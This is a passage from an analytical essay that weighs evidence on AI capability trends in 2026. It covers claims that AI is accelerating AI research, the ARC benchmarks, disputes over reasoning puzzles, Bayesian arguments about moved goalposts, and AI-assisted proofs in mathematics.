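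The estimate rests largely on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

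METR's central estimate is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's account of software work. If writing code were a third of AI research, even instant code would speed the research up only 1.5 times. The part of METR's estimate due to AI is a speedup of about 1.8 times. By Amdahl's law, that requires AI to have sped up work that used to take at least 44% of research time. AI research isn't ordinary software work, and a true figure of 1.3 would fit Narayanan's account easily. But if METR's central estimate is right, AI is already helping with more than typing code.

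Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's public statements also changed quickly. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already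 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company can meet it by either observing such progress or expecting it, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended share filing on 10 November it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast by a company about to sell shares. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

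She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence similarly, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. The next step may be hard to measure, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that even the research skills of publicly available models had become harder to assess.

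In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment.

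This is close to what we would expect from Narayanan's account of software, since AI had taken over most of the writing without making the whole process much faster. In late November, however, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements*. Both statements could be true if much changed in a few weeks, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives researchers. An index is better evidence than an interview remark, but Google compiled this one itself.

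The evidence therefore suggests some acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but the size is very uncertain. The evidence on whether the acceleration will compound is much weaker.

### What self-improvement would leave unchanged

Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but told the Seoul audience that he wasn't very worried about it. He thinks people conflate four kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence.

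He points out that "self-improvement" could mean an LLM that suggests thousands of small changes to a training program and keeps the ones that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects something closer to the modest version first, with large gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. METR's finding fits this quite well, because it concerns well-specified tasks. An early test by his own group fits too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects but wrote papers that the experts rejected.

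His other reply is that many limits lie outside the AI system. New treatments need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, and redesigning a neural network doesn't make a disease run its course faster. Some limits are inherent in the problem. Nobody will forecast the exact weather a year ahead, however intelligent they are, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast.

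Narayanan even agrees that AGI is already here, if AGI means AI capable of transforming the economy. He thinks today's models could transform it over a couple of decades without improving, as people dealt with problems of reliability, old computer systems, unwritten professional knowledge and regulation.

Narayanan's point about clinical trials is convincing. He is less convincing when he says that the next model release will not solve the barriers to economic effects, because reliability is one of them. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan himself, recommend that developers design and optimise agents for reliability, which is work that AI labs can do. A model that learned a company's habits in its first month, as a new employee does, would also need less of the slow integration he describes. An AI system might even help a company reorganise, which an electric motor could not do for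 a factory owner. Some of his speed limits could therefore rise as AI improves, even if others do not.

### Whether "normal" means inevitable

Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, attacks the framework from the other side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk she gave on 23 November, she argues that calling AI normal fits it into a familiar story in which science and technology always move forward and people call the result progress. She says the prophets of doom and of abundance both tell people they have no choice, and she thinks "normal" carries a milder form of the same message. She also asks what has changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil*. In her view, AI still doesn't work as advertised, and people have just got used to the claims.

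Watters draws on the historian David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), which describes how American industry automated its machine tools. Manufacturers could have recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, but they mostly chose tools that ran on programs written in an office. Noble argued that they did so partly because it gave managers more control over the shop floor. On this account, the path of automation depended on who had power, and a different group might have chosen a different machine.

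Part of her criticism is mistaken. She takes "normal" to mean mundane, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own future. Narayanan told the Seoul audience that AI owning and running companies would be dystopian even if the AI behaved well, and that politics should prevent this. Her claim that AI doesn't work is also hard to maintain given the Riemann proof.

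But Narayanan's statements support her main point better than her reading of the title does. He said that economically transformative AI might take a couple of decades "but we will definitely get there". STABL's founding statement lists resistance to driverless cars as an example of standing in the way of progress. On this view, people can decide how AI spreads and perhaps how fast, but hardly whether it spreads. The framework's usual comparisons, electricity and the internet, also encourage this view because nearly everyone ended up adopting them.

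### What would count against the framework

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that they consider their thesis a very weak claim and that many readers find it almost a tautology. Few people would deny that AI has to reach users before it affects them. The prediction that its effects will take decades could more easily be wrong.

Software is the best place to test this view, because programmers adopted agents early. If most software companies had reorganised around agents by 2030, and the successful ones had far fewer engineers, the slowest stage would have taken only years. Layoffs alone wouldn't show this, since Narayanan found that companies blaming AI for job cuts were under financial pressure anyway. His rule about agents could be tested sooner, and would fail if hospitals, banks and airlines began to leave general-purpose agents unsupervised in high-stakes work and had no more accidents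 than before.

STABL plans to repeat its tests of open-ended research with better models. If experts began to accept the agents' papers while METR's measure of acceleration kept rising, the gap Narayanan describes between checkable and open-ended tasks would be closing. Another mathematical proof, or a model that made its successor cheaper to run, would be much weaker evidence of that, because he already expects such progress.

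The framework is harder to test because Narayanan calls it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. If AI transformed the economy in five years, he could reply that the discontinuity had come and that the framework had been right until then. That reply would be logically fair, but of little use to anyone who had planned for a slow transition. He could reduce the problem by saying in advance how much open-ended research would have to speed up for him to count it as a discontinuity.

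Slow effects in 2027 would only weakly support the framework, because most people who expect an explosion expect it later. The support would be much stronger if everyone agreed that a model was reliable, cheap and good at most office work, and most offices still hardly changed over the next ten years.

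## What a present failure says about the future

LeCun, Marcus and Sutton all point to things that LLMs can't do and conclude that more work of the same kind won't change that. People have made this kind of argument since the first LLMs, so we can check how earlier versions turned out.

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a spring 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the reasoning model's low score, along with slow progress on similar problems, was strong evidence against AGI arriving very soon. The benchmark is a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. The post expected models to be only "somewhat better" two years later, but after eighteen months GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. That doesn't refute the whole argument, because the post also said that a high score would not make a model AGI.

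In the author's second example, OpenAI's o4-mini played hangman and denied that "butterfly" contains a B. A commenter tried the same prompt and the game went fine. So the model could play hangman, but not reliably.

### Three ARC tests

The ARC tests come from Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe puzzles that combine several rules, such as cropping a picture to its frame, resizing the shapes in it and fitting them into matching holes. They tried the puzzles on about 400 members of the public, who got roughly two-thirds of their attempts right. Each puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two people.

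In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so this was effectively zero, which doesn't show how far a model is from succeeding. By December 2025, ARC Prize had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 95.8% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Small systems improved too. The winning score in the foundation's contest, where winning entries can run offline, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

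ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a level as

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a fairly efficient person took and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. At release, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

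GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with software adapted to it. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted software. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted that month. Scores jump suddenly partly because the formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that used to take four times as many actions as a human on a level, and now takes the same number, goes from 6% to 100% on that level.

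Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff also guessed that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played it about as efficiently as people do.

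### Why a model fails

The same score of zero can have quite different causes, and they differ in what they suggest about the future.

Sometimes a network fails because its developers trained it in the wrong way. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up base LLMs, which have only learned to predict text, by a factor of more than 10,000. Chollet and colleagues note that the best scores on the first ARC test still stayed around 34%. In late 2024, a preview of o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The newest base LLMs still did badly on that first test in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

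This failure has persisted through an enormous increase in scale. That is good evidence against text prediction alone as a road to general intelligence, but not against every system called an LLM.

In other cases the network can do the task but fails because of the software around it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the ARC-AGI-3 game TR87 without a "harness", software that manages what a model sees, remembers and can use. With one, it scored 97.1%. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without a harness. The two scores without a harness were identical, so nobody could have told from them which failure a harness would fix.

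GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. It scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI said the model would beat Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, if it kept its reasoning.

Which set-up is fairer is debatable. In the standard version, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted version, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and software condenses long histories. Astra scored at least 96.7% in the adapted version even on its lowest reasoning setting, so the memory mattered more than the amount of thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard version. But the people in its trials remembered their own thoughts between moves, so the adapted version seems the fairer comparison with them.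 A harness that contains hand-written strategies for the games is a less fair test of the model, because some of the intelligence comes from whoever wrote the strategies.

A model can also succeed at a price too high to be practical. When the preview of o3 scored 88% on the first ARC test, Chollet and colleagues estimated that it cost $20,000 per puzzle. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the original cost at $4,500 and calculates a 390-fold improvement; the $20,000 estimate would make it about 1,700-fold. In December 2024 no LLM could solve these puzzles at a sensible price, but that was a poor guide to what LLMs could do even a year later.

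Finally, a task can be impossible. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a river-crossing puzzle about actors and their agents. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In the original experiments, the researchers tested the models on six or more pairs with a boat that held three people, but no solver can get six pairs across in a boat that size.

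This kind of impossibility justifies the word "never" because it is proved from the puzzle itself rather than inferred from failed attempts. Nobody has a comparable proof that LLMs can't become generally intelligent, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument falls short of one.

### Apple's puzzles

The impossible crossings were a small part of the Apple study, which became one of the best-known arguments that reasoning models don't really reason. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves.

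Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always succeeded with five disks, which take 31 moves. Reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell close to zero. As the puzzles became too hard, the models wrote less reasoning, although they could have written much more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

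Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote mostly with Claude Opus. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, according to The Decoder. But one of his three main objections was clearly right, that the river crossings with six or more pairs had no solution. The Apple team removed those crossings from a revised version of the study, but pointed out that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can be solved in only 11 moves.

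Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of room to write their answers, but that doesn't explain much of the collapse. At about 10 tokens a move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before that and suggested that the models were ending their answers early. But stopping early wouldn't explain illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around the fortieth of 255.

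Lawsen also asked several models for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The Apple team answered that the program is well known and probably in the training data, and that they wanted to study reasoning without tools. That is a legitimate aim, but someone forecasting AI capabilities should count the ability to write the program, because future systems will also be able to use computers.

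Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that each side was partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without progress. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

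Five months after the Apple study, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave every move to a fresh copy of a model and sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and the votes are independent and split between the right answer and a single wrong one, the vote goes the right way with probability

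$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.99, the chance of finishing a million moves without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to about 99%. Small models without reasoning training were good enough for this.

People had divided the puzzle into steps in advance, so this success was in carrying out a plan and doesn't show that a single model could write out the whole solution. But the Apple team had found that models failed even when given the algorithm, and changing the set-up got around that failure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a more general reason why such collapses can disappear quickly. Errors multiply across steps, as in LeCun's argument, so a small gain in accuracy per step lets models complete much longer tasks, and progress that looks negligible on short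 tests can be large on long ones.

| Claimed barrier | Early result | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 for any AI system | About 34% in early 2024 | 98.5% in November 2026 | Reasoning training and more computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 for LLMs that only predict text | Poor before 2024 | Still poor in March 2026 | Scale alone, which didn't help |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% in May 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 | Better reasoning models, perhaps with practice on similar puzzles |
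| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | At most 0.5% in March 2026 | 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 | Better models |
| Tower of Hanoi | Collapse at about 8 disks in June 2025 | 20 disks in November 2025 | One move per model call, with voting |

### A worked example

Someone who sees a model fail can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their mind. Let $D$ be the view that LLMs are a dead end for general intelligence, $L$ the view that they lead to it, and $E$ a new piece of evidence. The rule is

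$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid L)}.$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence is under each view. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the example leaves out positions between the two views.

Suppose you start at even odds that LLMs are a dead end, and they then fail a new test. You'd expect this failure if they are a dead end, but you'd half expect it even if they aren't, since most new tests start with low scores. If the failure is 1.5 times as likely when LLMs are a dead end, the odds become 1.5 to 1. The probability of a dead end then rises from 50% to 60%, quite a small change for a result that may have looked devastating.

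Before anyone tries again, you estimate the chance that LLMs will pass the test within two years. You put it at 0.2 if they are a dead end and 0.7 if they aren't. They pass. The odds are now

$$1.5\times\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx 0.43,$$

which means a 30% probability of a dead end. The success has moved you further than the failure did, because you had predicted it with much more confidence on one view than on the other.

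Then you learn that the developers had trained their models for that test. A dead-end technology could easily pass after such training, so its probability of passing should have been 0.6 rather than 0.2. If the 0.7 stays the same, the odds are $1.5\times 0.6/0.7\approx 1.29$, and the probability of a dead end is 56%, close to the 60% it was before the success.

Some evidence suggests that this last step applies to the ARC puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours, but nobody had told the model the code or mentioned ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that leading models had probably trained on a lot of ARC-like material, whether or not their developers intended it.

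Results from smaller models suggest the same thing. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8% in October. So a model can do well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without being able to learn an unfamiliar game in ARC-AGI-3, which is roughly what you'd expect if practice had helped with the puzzles. A poor set-up may explain part of the gap, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

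ARC-AGI-3 is harder to practise for, because the foundation deliberately made the secret games unlike the public ones. Success on it should probably count for more, although a laboratory could have generated thousands of its own practice games in the months after March.

### Moving the goalposts

In September 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "neverending shell game". He described sceptics who say that AI can't do something, then, once it does, claim that nobody ever doubted it would and promise to think again when AI does the next thing. Aaronson recalled that 20 years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. He counted himself among those who had been wrong.

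The worked example shows the problem with the habit. A critic who gave the dead-end view a 60% probability and then saw LLMs pass an unpractised test should now give it 30%. If the critic finds a new test that LLMs fail, and this failure is again 1.5 times as likely if the dead-end view is true, the probability rises to 39%, not back to 60%. Even 39% is too high if the critic went through dozens of tests to find one that LLMs failed, because such a search would probably succeed whichever view is true.

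A critic can't count a failure as evidence that LLMs are a dead end and also say that a success would have meant nothing. The critic here puts the probability of a dead end at 60%, and gives LLMs a 20% chance of passing the first test if they are a dead end and a 70% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of a pass is then $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.7=0.4$. A pass lowers the probability of a dead end to 30%, and a failure raises it to 80%. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average to the original 60%. The average must always equal the starting probability, so a critic who would stay at 60% after a success must also stay there after a failure.

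The forum post about o3 is right that passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, just as a driver needs good eyesight but also needs other skills. But if failing the test is evidence against AGI, passing it must be at least weak evidence in favour.

Not everyone who brings out a new test is playing Aaronson's shell game. The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it has kept to that while calling Astra's results meaningful progress. AI took about five years to do well on the first ARC test, about 15 months on the second and less than six months on the third. It seems to be getting harder to write a test that people find easy and AI can't soon pass, although three tests are too few to establish a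 trend and laboratories paid more attention to each new one.

People have also questioned a test only after a model did well on it. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's success on the first ARC test, weeks earlier, was evidence of intelligence or the test was a poor measure of it. The doubt was reasonable, because the entries in the first ARC contest, in 2020, had between them solved 49% of the secret puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. But a test with that flaw was already a poor measure when LLMs did badly on it.

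Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, handled the September result better than Aaronson's sceptic would have. He accepted reports that Astra was a genuine advance but denied that it was AGI. He also felt vindicated, because he has long argued that AI needs symbols, and Astra kept track of the games in a compact symbolic notation it had made up. He predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" before the evidence came in, but the prediction would be more useful with a number and a date, since every model so far has had many problems with some kind of task.

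Enthusiasts have the opposite habit of counting only the tests that LLMs pass. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". On the same day, ARC Prize published a score of 62.7% from its standard set-up. A reader who knew only the higher score would have thought that nothing was left to fix. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overcorrects by crediting only the harness, which would have done little for a model that couldn't work out the games.

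The same invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on which results are counted. Suppose people name five barriers in advance, and each has a 0.2 chance of falling within two years if LLMs are a dead end and a 0.7 chance if they aren't. Three fall and two stand. Starting from even odds, an enthusiast who counts only the three that fell puts the probability of a dead end at 2%, while a critic who counts only the two that stood puts it at 88%. Counting all five gives 14%.

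Even 14% implies too much confidence, because the calculation treats the barriers as independent. Reasoning training helped with all three ARC tests, so counting them as three separate successes largely means counting the same one three times.

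## Whether success in checkable tasks carries over to other work

A computer can mark the ARC puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and most of the other tests that LLMs have passed, but it can't mark most paid work. No program can tell whether a marketing plan is good or whether a nurse calmed a frightened patient. People who accept all of AI's 2026 results in mathematics can therefore still disagree about what they imply for other work.

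### Why a checker helps

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works even when a model rarely succeeds, because the model can try many times and training strengthens the attempts that worked. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is right is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99% for 5,000. Software can pick out the correct attempt with almost no computation.

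A task can be checkable even if nobody knows the answer beforehand. The research group Epoch AI publishes open mathematical problems, each with a program that can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid in a fraction of a second, however hard it is to find one.

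Now suppose that a fallible judge, perhaps another LLM, replaces the software. It accepts every right attempt, but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Among the attempts it accepts, the share that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.001 and $f$ is 0.01, that share is only 9%. Although the judge accepts only one bad attempt in a hundred, training would mostly reinforce mistakes the judge missed. If the model already gets the task right half the time, the share with the same judge is 99%. So a fallible judge may be good enough to teach a model ordinary work, but nearly useless for work at the limit of what anyone can do. Laboratories can add more judges or have people check a sample, which helps but costs more.

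It also has to be practical to make many attempts. A model can write a thousand proofs overnight, but nobody can run a thousand clinical trials to find the best drug candidate.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics has the best checker. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, whose kernel, a small program, tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

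On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns how far the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, can stray from a standard estimate, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant $C$ and all $x\ge 2$,

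$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x.$$

According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof has about 17 million lines of code and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and several independently written proof-checking kernels accepted it. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not release it. Nobody, including him, can yet explain the whole argument.

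Alpöge contributed a lot. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. He says he had two ideas working together in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a similar question about simpler objects. Stepanov's argument uses polynomials that are zero several times over at one point, as $(x-2)^3$ is at 2, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating this with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him from about that stage.

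The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

People disagree about how much guidance those agents had. OpenAI described the human input as very small. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same approach with Alpöge, says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of their unpublished work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs, and that the two methods were similar. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach, and choosing it may have been much of the difficulty. In November, he and Alpöge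 used a lot of AI help to prove a stronger result that involves no outside force.

OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. Almost all of its results came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 with new results in *On mass-produced math*. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%, using an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result. It completely solved about 6% of all the problems it was given, a remarkably high rate for open problems.

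OpenAI chose which problems to try, so a count based on somebody else's list is useful. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so AI was not mostly solving problems that need only one counterexample.

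Within mathematics, the ability carries over from one field to another. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant field. Sauer thought the two problems "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

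### The comparison with Deep Blue

Gary Marcus thinks the Riemann proof is amazing but is little evidence about general intelligence. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that it depended on resources that a field like medicine doesn't have: an exceptional mathematician who steered the work for months, the Lean checker, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built. The proof reminds him of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by what Marcus calls brute force but didn't generalise to much else.

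Marcus has good evidence about the guidance. In August, Anthropic had set Claude to work on the same hypothesis with almost no help. Scientific American reported that Claude coordinated 60 copies of itself and tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people supervising it mostly told it to keep going. The hypothesis places infinitely many special points, the zeros of the zeta function, on one line, and Anthropic reported that Claude raised the proven minimum share on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. But the mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from those methods to a proof of the hypothesis. Three months later, Claude proved the hypothesis with Alpöge's guidance. The models may have improved in between, so it is hard to measure how much the guidance contributed.

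The argument about Lean is weaker. OpenAI published complete Lean proofs for only 42% of its October results, so its model could find many proofs without producing a formal version. But Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results without Lean certificates and none with them. Lean seems to matter more for knowing which proofs to trust than for finding them. The Riemann proof is also about eight times as long as Lean's library, mathlib, so Claude wrote far more formal mathematics than it was given.

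"Brute force" is a poor description too. Deep Blue searched chess positions and could do nothing else. Claude had an idea about theta lifts that surprised a specialist, and people use other versions of Claude to write software and draft contracts. Marcus had heard of no new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's note had described the theta lift idea two days before Marcus wrote.

These objections don't rule out a modest version of the comparison. One network can contain many skills that its developers trained separately, much as a decathlete trains for the javelin and the hurdles. On this view, Claude would be general because Anthropic taught it many things, and getting better at mathematics would not make it a better negotiator. Marcus came closer to this position in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's October system could be a real step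 toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data, and that nobody could tell which because OpenAI had disclosed so little.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson takes a much more expansive view. He knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but he thinks anyone who dwells on this misunderstands mathematics, which eventually advances science and technology too. He has no doubt that if people understood the ideas in all 372 solutions, some would prove useful. At dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

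Aaronson and Marcus contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Neither expects the proof to be useful next year. Aaronson is optimistic about what the theorems will lead to, while Marcus doubts what the model can do elsewhere, and both could be right. They disagree on whether the ability that found these proofs is tied to fields with a formal checker. Marcus thinks it mostly is. Aaronson doesn't discuss other fields in any detail, but after the year's surprises he won't predict a limit.

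Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, nearly agrees with Marcus about which tasks the methods can master, but he is alarmed by it. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Marcus could both accept that, but they would disagree about how much important work is more like proving a theorem than planning a wedding.

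Marcus adds that the proof hardly moved Anthropic's share price in after-hours trading. That is some evidence about what investors expect the company to earn, but very little about what Claude can do.

### Research papers and research taste

Machine learning research is a good test of whether success in checkable tasks carries over to other work. It involves plenty of mathematics and code, which LLMs are good at, but a paper can have correct equations and working code and still not be worth reading.

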